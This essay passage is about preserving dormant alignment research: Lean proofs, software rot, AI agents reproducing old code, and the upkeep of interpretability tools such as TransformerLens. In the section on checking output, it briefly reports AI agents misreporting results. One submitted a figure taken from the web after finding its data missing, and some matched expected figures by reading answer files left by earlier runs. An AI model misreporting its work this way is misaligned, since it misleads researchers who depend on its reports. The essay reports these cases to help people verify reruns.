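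> If people and AI systems both keep this kind of information, they may form similar concepts, and researchers could then look for human concepts inside an AI system. We use redundancy because "far away" needs a definition of distance, while redundancy can be tested directly. To test it, redraw one part of the system at random, given all the others, then do the same for the next part, and see what information survives. As an exercise, suppose two bits agree 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they are redrawn in turn, each time given the other, how much of the original value survives 20 redraws? Almost none, because each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original by 0.8, and 0.8 to the power of 20 is about 0.01. If the bits always agreed, the value would survive forever. The first definition kept only what survives unlimited redrawing, and it took three weeks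 to see that this discards nearly everything in small, noisy systems. Nobody knows how many redraws to allow, or whether the choice changes which concepts come out. This work is worth taking up again if someone finds a measure of approximate redundancy that needs no arbitrary cut-off, or if very different AI models turn out to share many internal concepts.

A reader who does the exercise discovers the main weakness of the first definition, which the ordinary summary doesn't mention.

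### Recorded conversations

Recording researchers talking takes much less work than writing all this. Abram Demski, an independent researcher who lives partly on grants and donations, ran a project with four mentees in spring 2025. He recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining his research agenda. But he dislikes listening to himself, so he found it hard to edit the recordings or even review other people's edits. In January 2026 he began uploading them with minimal AI editing, starting with two. He describes the recordings as a thorough snapshot of his thinking about AI safety and decision theory as of spring 2025.

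Newcomers' questions in a recorded conversation can draw out details that an expert writing alone would omit, as the sapphire case suggests. But recordings are slow to watch and hard to search, and viewers can't ask their own questions. A transcript and an index of the questions would help with searching and should take only a few hours to make with AI.

Demski's experience also suggests that a group should agree in advance to release recordings nearly unedited, since otherwise they may sit on someone's computer until the agenda has ended. The meetings probably preserved more than the videos will. Two of the mentees went on to co-author one of his papers, and the regular meetings continued after the project.

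### What a proof in Lean preserves

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians who use it share a large library of checked results called Mathlib. If an agenda's main results are theorems, proving them in Lean lets successors rely on them without rechecking each argument.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, shows how valuable a written distillation can be. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by about 100 mathematicians. In 2015, Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* reported that perhaps only four living people understood it, all aged between 66 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," one of them said. Two of the four had been working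 since 1982 on a distillation, a shorter and better organised version of the proof. Just over half of it was in print. They had trouble recruiting successors because many younger mathematicians thought the job was already done.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious of which involved a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reaches the theorem by a different route. Successors now have a guarantee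 of correctness that no distillation could give them. But the Lean version follows the original proof rather than the simplified one, and it is far too long for anyone to learn the subject by reading it.

### What a proof in Lean leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. He also looked at 290 papers that the AI company OpenAI had released with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. This could be a worse problem for alignment, where researchers still disagree about definitions. A theorem about "agents" could be correct but say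 little about the AI systems that motivated it.

A Lean proof also doesn't explain why anyone wanted the theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard ran the code and confirmed it works, but in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", since experts already trusted the theorem. His grant for formalising Fermat (translating a proof into checkable code) also requires him to make a document that helps people explore the modern proof. He doubted that Anthropic would make such a document, though the company did publish a written walk-through of the older proof it used.

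Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that formal proofs are worth little if nobody uses them. When a company produced AI-written code for a sphere-packing theorem, the mathematicians already formalising the theorem found it easier to discard the code and start again than to clean it up. Because a Lean file can be correct and still go unused, it should come with a distillation.

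### How much AI has reduced the cost

Buzzard received £1 million over five years for his Fermat project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents completed the formalization in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens (chunks of text). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at a comparable model's list price, though Anthropic presumably paid less. The comparison with the grant is only rough, because Buzzard had also promised to contribute to Mathlib and to write his guide for human readers.

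The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a map of the theorems and described each one in ordinary language. Plain explanations were therefore useful alongside the code, even for AI systems.

Few alignment papers need anything on this scale. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. For a typical theoretical agenda, the main expense is now probably researchers' time checking the definitions. The Dovetail fellowship once dropped a plan to pay for Lean proofs, but these tools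 would make such a plan much easier to carry out.

A team without the resources for even this could formalise its definitions and theorem statements but not its proofs. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) does this for the classification of finite simple groups. This approach records exactly what the team believed it had proved, but omitting the proofs removes a useful check on whether the formal statements are right. Buzzard considers Axiom's finished proof by far the strongest evidence that its Lean statement of the classification is right.

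### Keeping Lean proofs usable

Lean and its libraries also change. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that when a website's owners rechecked the 26 Lean files behind its pages, two no longer compiled under the newest release. For eight theorems in the other files, Lean now listed an extra axiom because the new release proved the same facts differently, though the theorems' meaning had not changed. The sample is small, but it shows that a proof can need repairs even if nobody edits it.

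Saving the exact versions of Lean and its libraries should keep an old proof checkable, but a successor who wants to combine it with newer results will have to update it. Updating a large proof can take a lot of computing time and memory. Anthropic's Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and Buzzard ran out of memory on his own machine before the company lent him a larger one.

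Getting the most reusable results into Mathlib would pass much of this upkeep to its maintainers. But according to The Next Web, Mathlib has about 3,000 open submissions and does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code. A group that wants to do this should start well before its money runs out.

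## Why abandoned research code stops working

A Lean proof depends mainly on one language and its library, while a machine-learning experiment may depend on dozens of software packages, a type of graphics chip, a trained model, a dataset and a company's online service. Other people control all of these and can change them after the researchers have left. When unchanged code stops working because of such changes, programmers call it software rot.

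The biophysicist Konrad Hinsen prefers the term software collapse because he thinks a program fails more like a house in an earthquake than like spoiling food. In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), he describes four layers of scientific software. From bottom to top, they are operating systems and other general software, tools that many sciences share, tools for one discipline, and scripts that researchers write for a single project. A change in any layer can break the layers above it. The project scripts are especially exposed because almost nobody maintains them after the project ends.

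### One repository over five years

Imagine a small group publishes code that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer to a question is false. The code downloads an open model and a dataset of questions, records the model's activity with a library such as TransformerLens, and trains a simple classifier on the recordings. It finds out which answers are false by sending each one to a larger model that a company runs online. The group reports 83% accuracy and then loses its funding.

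Sometimes outsiders can't reproduce a result even on the day the code is released. For example, an author might remove ambiguous questions from the dataset by hand and never write down which ones. Nobody notices, because the cleaned file is on the author's laptop.

A package is probably the first thing to break. The repository lists the packages it needs but not their versions, so a new user gets the latest ones. Within a year, one of them has removed a function the code calls. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, made a similar change in December 2022 when it removed the name np.int, which a lot of older code used. The resulting crash is usually easy to fix. A changed default setting is more dangerous because the program still runs but gives a different result.

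In the second year, the company retires the model that labelled the answers, and nobody outside the company has a copy. A newer model will label some answers differently, so accuracy figures based on its labels won't be comparable with the published 83%.

In the third year, the university that might host a revival replaces its graphics chips. Packages such as PyTorch, which runs neural networks, are compiled for particular generations of chip, so an old build may not run on a new chip. Newer drivers are less of a problem because they usually still run old builds. A newer PyTorch would work, but it is incompatible with the old interpretability library, and updating that library breaks the group's own scripts.

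In the fourth year, the dataset disappears after a copyright complaint, and the open model's owner uploads a revised version under the same name. Two newcomers arrive in the fifth year, find another copy of the questions, and eventually get the program running. It reports 71%. Half a dozen things have changed, and the newcomers can't tell which one caused the drop or whether the original figure was wrong.

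The later failures could easily come in a different order. A company might retire a model within months, for example.

### How often published code runs

The largest measurements cover ordinary scientific code more than experiments on AI models. For *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016), Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting had student assistants look for the code behind computer-systems papers and try to build it. The study started with 601 papers and examined the 402 whose results relied on code (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, 2015). For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran R code from Dataverse, Harvard's public data archive, using three versions of R and allowing up to an hour per file.

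Two other studies ran Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, text and saved output in one document. A program can compare the saved output with the results of a rerun. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, used notebooks of every kind from the code-hosting site GitHub. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, used only notebooks connected to published papers.

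| Study | Code tried | Built or ran | Gave the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | Code for 402 computer-systems papers | 32.3% within 30 minutes; 48.3% with no time limit | Not checked |
| Trisovic and colleagues | R files from 2,109 research packages | 25% as published; 40% after automatic repairs | Checked for three packages |
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 Python notebooks | 24.11% | 4.03% |
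| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 Python notebooks with listed packages | 7.6% | 5.6% |

These success rates are not directly comparable. The figures for R leave out files that exceeded the time limit, and counting those as failures would cut the 40% to about 20%. The failures in computer systems include code that the assistants never obtained. One author had lost everything when three disks crashed at once, and another said that only a student who had since left knew how to operate the prototype. Success also depends on the skill of the person trying. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* invited volunteers to recheck the builds and judge whether someone with ordinary skill in the field could get each one to work.

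Code that runs may still give a different result. Only about one in six of the notebooks that ran for Pimentel and colleagues gave the original output, compared with nearly three in four for Samuel and Mietchen. Pimentel and colleagues' sample probably contained many homework exercises, which may explain some of the gap. Output can also differ without any error, because it can include a date or a random number. Machine-learning results often vary slightly between runs, so anyone checking them needs to know how much variation to expect.

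Much of this code was probably never complete enough for a stranger to run, so not all of the failures are due to rot. Of the 118,483 GitHub notebooks that came with a list of required packages, 75,059 failed during installation. Notebooks with a list failed because of a missing package more often (45%) than notebooks without a list (31%), which the researchers ran with a large bundle of common scientific packages installed. The lists must often have been incomplete. The automatic repairs to the R files mostly replaced file paths that existed only on the author's computer and installed missing libraries.

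None of the four studies tested the same code when it was new, so they can't show how quickly it decayed. However, when Samuel and Mietchen reran their own testing program after two years, they had to fix outdated functions and conflicts between packages.

Many broken notebooks are easy to repair. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) examined 34,659 popular notebooks that didn't run and classed 21.3% as beyond restoring. Some of the rest needed only the right setup, though others would run only in part.

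Reviving an agenda takes more than running code. In 2021 slides for ReScience, a journal of computational replications, the neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier separates five questions: whether you can rerun your program, whether you get the same results, whether somebody else can get them, whether somebody could write the program again from your description, and whether they could use it on different data. The large studies mostly address the first three, but extending an agenda to a new case depends more on the last two.

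### What still worked after ten years

In 2019 Hinsen and Rougier challenged scientists to rerun the code behind papers they had published at least ten years earlier. According to Perkel's *Challenge to scientists* (Nature, 2020), 35 people entered 43 papers and completed 28 reports. Of the first 13 reports to appear, only two described failures.

That is far better than the rates in the table, but the volunteers cared about reproducibility and were working on their own code. Even so, Rougier no longer remembered exactly how a program he wrote at 16 worked. The neuroscientist Melanie Stefan still had her models but not all of the parameter values, so she couldn't reproduce part of her study. Hinsen had carefully backed up his code on magnetic tape in the early 1990s but no longer had a machine that could read it.

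Many participants found code in older languages easiest to reuse. One physicist's Fortran program from 1996 needed only a few changes. But he had processed its results in Visual Basic, which Microsoft had since abandoned, so he had to recreate a 1990s Windows computer on his Mac. A water leak had destroyed the notes that recorded which version he had used. Code in newer languages tends to rely on outside libraries that change quickly. Machine-learning code relies on them heavily, so it will probably stop working sooner than Fortran code.

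Hinsen sees four ways to deal with changes in the software that research code depends on. Researchers can rewrite their code when it fails, repair it continually, make it robust to those changes, or build it on something stable. He knows of no proven technique for making code robust in this way. Most developers repair or rewrite, which works while somebody is paying attention. A dormant agenda has at most a part-time caretaker, so it should benefit more from stable foundations than an active one would.

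### What each remedy covers

The costs below are rough guesses for one small repository, assuming that its author is still available.

| Remedy | Likely cost | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions (a list of the exact version of every package) | An hour or two | Changes in packages | New chips, hosted models, packages that disappear |
| Container (a packaged copy of the operating system, libraries and code) | One or two days | Most software changes | The graphics driver and chip; any data or model left outside it |
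| Archived weights, data and hosted-model answers | A day, plus storage | Withdrawal or silent replacement | New questions for a retired hosted model |
| Small end-to-end test | One to three days, then a few hours a year | Breakage that nobody notices | Errors that appear only at full scale |
| Plain reference implementation | One to four weeks | Dependence on fast-changing libraries | Speed, and details that mattered in the original |
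| Software Heritage deposit | Minutes | Loss of the source code | Everything else needed to run it |

Pinning versions takes little effort but is unreliable by itself. In the GitHub study, 61% of the standard Python dependency files failed to install. Some pointed to files that no longer existed, and others needed a compiler or another package first.

A container avoids most of these problems by storing the installed software. However, it uses the graphics driver of the computer it runs on, so it can't make an old build work on a new chip. Collberg and Proebsting discuss similar difficulties with virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer. Future software may not open the image, and an old operating system may have security holes. Somebody also has to know what the container or virtual machine holds and how to use it. Espenschied and Rechert (2023), in *Software Preservation After the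 Internet*, consider managing that knowledge a key challenge in preserving software.

Storing model weights is often cheap. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a year at typical cloud prices. The licence may be a bigger obstacle than the price. The group in the example couldn't save the company's labelling model, but it could have saved all of its outputs. Newcomers could then repeat the original analysis, though they would still need another way to label new examples.

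An end-to-end test runs the whole experiment on a tiny model and checks the result. A computer can run it every month, but it helps only if somebody responds when it fails. Trisovic and colleagues found none of the common R testing libraries in the packages they studied. A plain reference implementation is a short, slow version of the core method with as few dependencies as possible. It takes more work than anything else in the table, but a newcomer can both read and run it.

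Software Heritage's *Software rot* (2025) describes a nonprofit archive with source code from more than 400 million projects. An astrophysicist whose code had vanished from the hosting site Bitbucket found all of it there. In the ten-year challenge, neither Roberto Di Cosmo, who founded the archive, nor his former collaborator could find their 1998 program until Di Cosmo discovered a copy in the archive. Dead links rarely start working again. All 49 repositories that Samuel and Mietchen found missing in 2021 were still missing two years later.

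Before adopting any of these remedies, a group should ask someone outside the project to run the code on a clean computer. This takes a day or two and would expose the missing cleaning step in the example while the author could still supply it. Anna Krystalli, a research software engineer, runs workshops in which participants try to reproduce each other's papers. She told Nature that these attempts often fail because the authors left out a detail that was obvious to them.

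### How well AI agents repair old code

AI agents have made some of this decay much easier to fix. *CORE-Bench* (2024) uses 270 tasks from 90 papers to test whether an agent can run a paper's code and answer questions about the results. Its developers' best agent initially scored 60% on the easiest level. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no instructions for setting up the software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores at this level of 35.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, both using the CORE-Agent set of tools.

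By June 2026 the most accurate agents were scoring close to 100%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the hardest level and tested newer agents on 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with one set of tools. Several other agents solved 97.4%, but the weakest pairing of model and tools solved 51.3%. On 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, two agents scored 100%.

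Scores rose only partly because models improved. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on the corrected tasks with OpenAI's own coding tools, about three times its 2025 score with CORE-Agent. Much of that difference must come from the tools and the corrections to the benchmark.

CORE-Bench's tasks are also easier than reviving a typical abandoned repository. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark draws on a site whose projects were already reproducible. An agent therefore has to restore a project that is known to have worked, with its code and data intact.

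Nadgir and colleagues partly addressed this with a small randomised experiment on 20 machine learning and social science papers. They did not limit the sample to papers known to be reproducible. Five of the researchers each attempted some papers alone and others with an agent. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent, and five of the 25 solo attempts reached the three-hour limit. The agent needed no help after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. The participants knew which condition they were in. Every paper needed less than 45 minutes of computing, so the gain could be smaller for larger experiments.

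Agents did best when they repaired the original code. In one benchmark task, a program crashed because its folder name was longer than a system setting allowed. The successful agents found the cause and changed one number. Targeted repairs like this succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% when an agent abandoned the code and wrote its own version. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it probably didn't arise just because agents rewrote the harder programs. A good paper is therefore a poor substitute for the original code, even if that code no longer runs.

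*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder job of rebuilding experiments without the original code. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, a task the graders divided into 8,316 parts. The best agent scored 21.0% when the benchmark appeared in April 2025, below people with machine-learning PhDs. That score is too old to show what agents could do by late 2026.

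An agent could probably fix the removed function and the incompatible PyTorch version in the imagined repository within hours, but it could not recover the retired labelling model or the author's deleted list of questions. A group with only a few days left should therefore save what nobody can regenerate, such as cleaned data, model weights, hosted models' answers and a record of undocumented choices, before trying to build a perfect container.

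### Knowing whether the output is right

Agents can also get old code running and still report the wrong number. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures, and the most common cause was a wrong measure or calculation (18 cases). One agent computed four correct scores and reported the wrong one. Another found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In a separate set of runs, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

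The benchmark's graders had an answer key, but for a dormant agenda the original team has to leave one. In the example, the key could include the range of accuracy from five runs with different random seeds, 81% to 85%. It could also include a test that ought to fail, such as training the classifier on shuffled labels. If half of the answers are false, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and a much higher figure would suggest that the program is leaking the answers.

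Saved intermediate results would help the newcomers explain why their accuracy was 71%. They could restore the old labels first. If accuracy returned to 83%, the new labelling model was the cause. If it didn't, they could restore the old weights and then the old data, changing one thing at a time.

The team should keep some of the expected results outside the repository. Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of the benchmark's original 45 hard tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left by an earlier run. An agent that does this will match the published figure without reproducing the result.

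If the original 83% came from a bug, a faithful rerun will give 83% again, so a match doesn't show that the result is correct. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of time saved leaves out what people learn about the code and data when they reproduce a result by hand. Newcomers who let an agent do the rerun could recover some of that understanding by changing one part of the experiment, writing down what they expect to happen, and then running it.

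## Keeping interpretability tools working

The imagined group in the last section recorded its model's activity with TransformerLens, a real library that has changed hands three times. Its history gives a rough idea of what it costs to keep a shared research tool working and who is willing to pay.

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's vectors. Gemma-3-4B-it, the example in *MicroLens* (2026), has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. Most software that runs a model returns only the output. An interpretability tool also saves the vectors after every layer and lets a researcher change some of them partway through to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers need this test because the vectors may contain information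 that the model never uses.

### Why these tools age quickly

Most open models run on code from Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains. Interpretability tools depend on how a model's code is arranged, which rarely matters to people who only want the model's answers. The arrangement differs between families of models. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and Llama, whose layers have different names. A program that looks up a layer by name in one will fail on the other.

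Tool developers can rewrite every model in one standard layout, as TransformerLens originally did. Researchers then see the same component names in every model, but somebody has to repeat the work for each new architecture, and the copy may not exactly match the original. Developers can instead wrap Hugging Face's code, as the NNsight library does. A wrapper runs the original model, but changes to Hugging Face's code can break it.

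One such change came with version 4.54 of Transformers. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had returned a tuple whose first item was the activations, but now they returned the activations directly. Code that asked for the first item would often still run but get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch. Dumas says the update caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp wrapper detected the problem on the first day because it runs a few checks whenever it loads a model, such as whether the activations have the expected shape and whether editing them affects the output.

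Sometimes a new kind of model fits an existing tool so badly that developers build a new one. TransformerLens assumed that every model ends by scoring each token in a vocabulary. A reward model, which developers use to rate another model's answers during training, ends with a rating instead. The *reward-lens* library (2026) therefore builds directly on Hugging Face's code.

### Three tools that their owners dropped

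Lucid, which Google researchers released in 2018, makes images that show what individual neurons in a vision model respond to. Its developers wrote it for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and never moved it to the second. Colab, Google's online notebook service, later dropped the first version, so Lucid's tutorials no longer ran there without changes. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Lucid's owners have archived the repository, which makes it read-only. The last change was in February 2023, and 85 issues remain open.

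Other people kept the method going. Somebody adapted a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2. Luna, a GitHub package built by developers with no connection to the original team, replaces Lucid for TensorFlow 2 users. *torch lucent* recreates Lucid in PyTorch. These people wanted the images for their own work, and the code was public.

Microscope was OpenAI's website of ready-made Lucid images. Its 2020 announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, describes images for every neuron in the significant layers of eight vision models (nine, in another paragraph). Producing them could take hundreds of hours on graphics chips. Each neuron had its own link, so a reader could quickly check a claim that a neuron detects cars. OpenAI planned to add more models within months. It is unclear whether the company still runs the site. If it doesn't, anyone without a copy of the images would need a working version of Lucid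 to generate them again.

Anthropic's PySvelte let researchers design interactive web graphics and use them from Python. Anthropic warned on the library's page that it was "totally unsupported" and that many features would need extra code from the user. It archived the repository on 23 December 2021. A developer writing on GitHub later found the library difficult to install and noted that it contained only one visualisation. The developer spent about a day on a copy made by Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, before deciding that the library should be simpler. Nanda and Alan Cooney later published CircuitsVis, a set of reusable graphics that *DreamReader* (2026) includes in its survey of interpretability toolkits.

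Some of the know-how behind these tools spread when researchers changed jobs. Chris Olah contributed to Microscope at OpenAI and later helped build Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for examining models. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda modelled much of TransformerLens on Garcon, which gave people outside the company a version of Garcon's interface.

### How TransformerLens changed hands

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after he left Anthropic and found the public tools extremely frustrating to use as an independent researcher. He later handed it to Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience and no research background.

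Meyer began part-time in April. Within a month he had dealt with every contribution waiting for review, many of which had long gone unanswered, and merged about 30 of them from about 20 people. Volunteers had evidently been willing to write code, but nobody had found time to review and merge it. Because he didn't do the research himself, he also talked to about a dozen users.

Meyer next promised that code written for version 2.0 would keep working until version 3.0. Earlier developers had renamed things between minor releases, so a project written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. He discovered some of these breaks while updating the library's demonstration notebooks.

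Adding new models was much harder. Contributors were unsure how to do it, and each rewritten model had to give the same outputs as Hugging Face's version. Even the smallest models in some families had seven billion parameters, which made them impractical for routine tests. Meyer listed several possible solutions and thought it "very likely" that none would work out, but TransformerLens adopted one of them, a general wrapper, two years later.

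By then it had another maintainer, Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer in an earlier job. Larson followed the redesign from the summer of 2025, started contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson (2026) announced the new version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April and called Meyer "an invaluable resource" in finishing it. The TransformerLens project page still lists Meyer as a maintainer. Because they overlapped for months, Larson could ask Meyer about the design, which he could not have done if he had inherited only the code.

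The new system keeps Hugging Face's model code and uses a small adapter for each architecture. The adapter identifies parts of the code such as the embedding, attention and normalisation. The library can then attach hooks with the same names to every model. Researchers use these hooks to read or change activations. Tests compare the new system's outputs with those of the original Hugging Face model.

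Many models share an architecture, so 48 adapters were enough to support about 9,000 models at launch. Meyer had put the figure for version 2 at 200. The 9,000 figure is partly theoretical, as he acknowledged when he called the beta version's support for almost 5,000 models "hypothetical". Users can look up which models the developers have tested from end to end.

Old notebooks mostly still run after the redesign, but a careless update could change their results. The old version adjusted each model's weights on loading, which preserved its predictions but changed some of its internal activations. The TransformerLens migration guide explains that the new version leaves the weights alone unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. If newcomers changed only the line that loads the model, a classifier trained on the old activations could give different answers without any error message. Larson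 also intends to remove the old loading system in the next major version, and may remove the old hook names too.

### What the upkeep cost

Three grants to Meyer are public. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the first in a report on the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on AI risk and similar problems. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* records the other two.

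| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $50,000 | Building open-source interpretability tools, before Meyer took over TransformerLens |
| April 2024 | $90,000 | A year as primary maintainer, including large changes to the code |
| July 2025 | $30,000 | Bridge funding |

The bridge funding began as a request on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. Meyer needed $13,000 for two months, including $3,000 for a mentee who had been contributing to the library. The full $30,000 would let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development to the end of the year.

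The last two grants total $120,000 for the 21 months from April 2024 to December 2025, or just under $70,000 a year. That may understate the cost of the work, since Meyer could have had other income for it. But the grants also paid for a major redesign, and routine upkeep of a finished tool should need much less. At the rate of the 2024 stipend, a caretaker working one day a week would cost $18,000 a year. One day a week would probably be enough for a small tool with few users, though it may be harder to find a competent person to work those hours than to raise the money.

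Donors had good reasons to support TransformerLens in particular, which many people were using at the time. A commenter on the Manifund page counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall said it had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a widely used training course. Nanda argued that good open tools speed up research by people outside large organisations.

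Even so, the money came in short instalments, and the managers of its main source, the Long-Term Future Fund, announced in 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). EA Funds has started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. It is open to individuals and small projects, but its managers mainly want to help people start something new, so a request for $18,000 to keep an old program running would be an odd fit. However, a few of the previous fund's managers will continue making grants elsewhere. Larson doesn't say in his announcement who pays for his work.

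A public research grant may be a steadier source of funding. NNsight's developers have an award from the US National Science Foundation and support from private donors (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). They also run a service that gives researchers remote access to large models, so they had more to offer a public funder than maintenance of a software library.

### Sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's change of priorities

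In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, which makes SAEs a useful test of what happens when a major laboratory loses interest in a method. An SAE is a neural network that learns to express another model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

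The tools remained in use. Besides SAELens, which Bloom started, *DreamReader* lists three other libraries for training SAEs or working with them. In an early 2026 update, Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, covered SAELens, announced work with Google DeepMind, and featured Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's open models. Google DeepMind had changed its research priorities but was still helping to supply others with the tools.

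Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had never depended on one laboratory. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Anthropic published similar work at around the same time as Smith's team. Sparse coding, the agenda that includes SAEs, had many times the staff of the small theoretical agendas in Arb Research's survey. Newer methods use much of the same software. In 2026 Neuronpedia added transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate what part of a model does, and a tool for tracing how features affect one another.

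This is encouraging for an agenda that several groups support, but SAEs were never dormant. The history of TransformerLens is a better guide to what happens to specialised code. In April 2024 its developers added a feature for inserting SAEs into a model, then removed it before releasing version 2.0. Its users lost nothing, because Bloom was already maintaining SAELens. If an agenda has no such maintainer, a general library's developers could remove its code for sensible reasons and nobody would take it over.

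### An agenda with no other users

None of these tools survived because someone wanted to preserve a dormant agenda. If three researchers build their own software for an agenda, it will therefore probably stop working soon after they leave, unless somebody pays a caretaker. They can reduce the caretaker's work by writing their code as a thin layer on top of a popular library, because other people will then write the adapters for new models. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for vision models, kept TransformerLens's names and hooks so that researchers could move easily between the two, and a small group could do the same.

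The caretaker would still have to update the thin layer when the library changes. TransformerLens 2.0 and 3.0 came out about two years apart, so one migration every two years is a reasonable guess. A group could also offer its main experiment to maintainers as a demonstration notebook or to teachers as a course exercise. They run these regularly, so someone might notice if the experiment breaks, but they will keep it only if it teaches something of general interest.

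A cheaper plan is to freeze the software with one small open model and stop supporting new ones. Nanda points out that researchers can work on many important interpretability problems with a small model in an online notebook, so the frozen copy would still support useful research. But people who revive the agenda will probably want to study newer models, which the frozen software won't load.

Newcomers could port the code when they revive the agenda. Larson is developing a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter for a new architecture, and the library's tests can show whether the adapted model still gives the right outputs. As porting gets easier, it makes less sense to pay someone to port a dormant agenda's code to every new model. But those tests can't check the agenda's own measurements, so newcomers will still need a record of expected results from the original team. For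 an interpretability tool, that record should include the small model's activations and the library's settings.

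## Maintained lists of open problems

A list of open problems helps newcomers decide what to try next by recording which questions the original researchers thought worth asking. Newcomers still have to make that decision even if a caretaker has kept the agenda's code running for years and they can reproduce the old results.

In 1963 a graduate student named Rob Kirby heard the mathematician John Milnor present seven open problems in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. In 1969 Kirby proved the last of them, with some restrictions, for five or more dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), he partly credits Milnor's list for this success, because it gave him more projects to choose from than the people around him could have. People reviving a dormant agenda may have nobody around them to suggest projects or to explain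 what a problem means, as other topologists could for Kirby. A list for a dormant agenda therefore needs more explanation than Milnor's did.

### Three lists from mathematics

The Kourovka Notebook collects problems in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Mikhail Kargapolov proposed it in 1965 at a symposium in the Russian village of Kourovka, and other mathematicians have kept it going since he died in 1976. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (21st issue, 2026, edited by Khukhro and Mazurov) reports that more than 500 people have contributed problems and that over three-quarters of the problems in the first two issues now have solutions.

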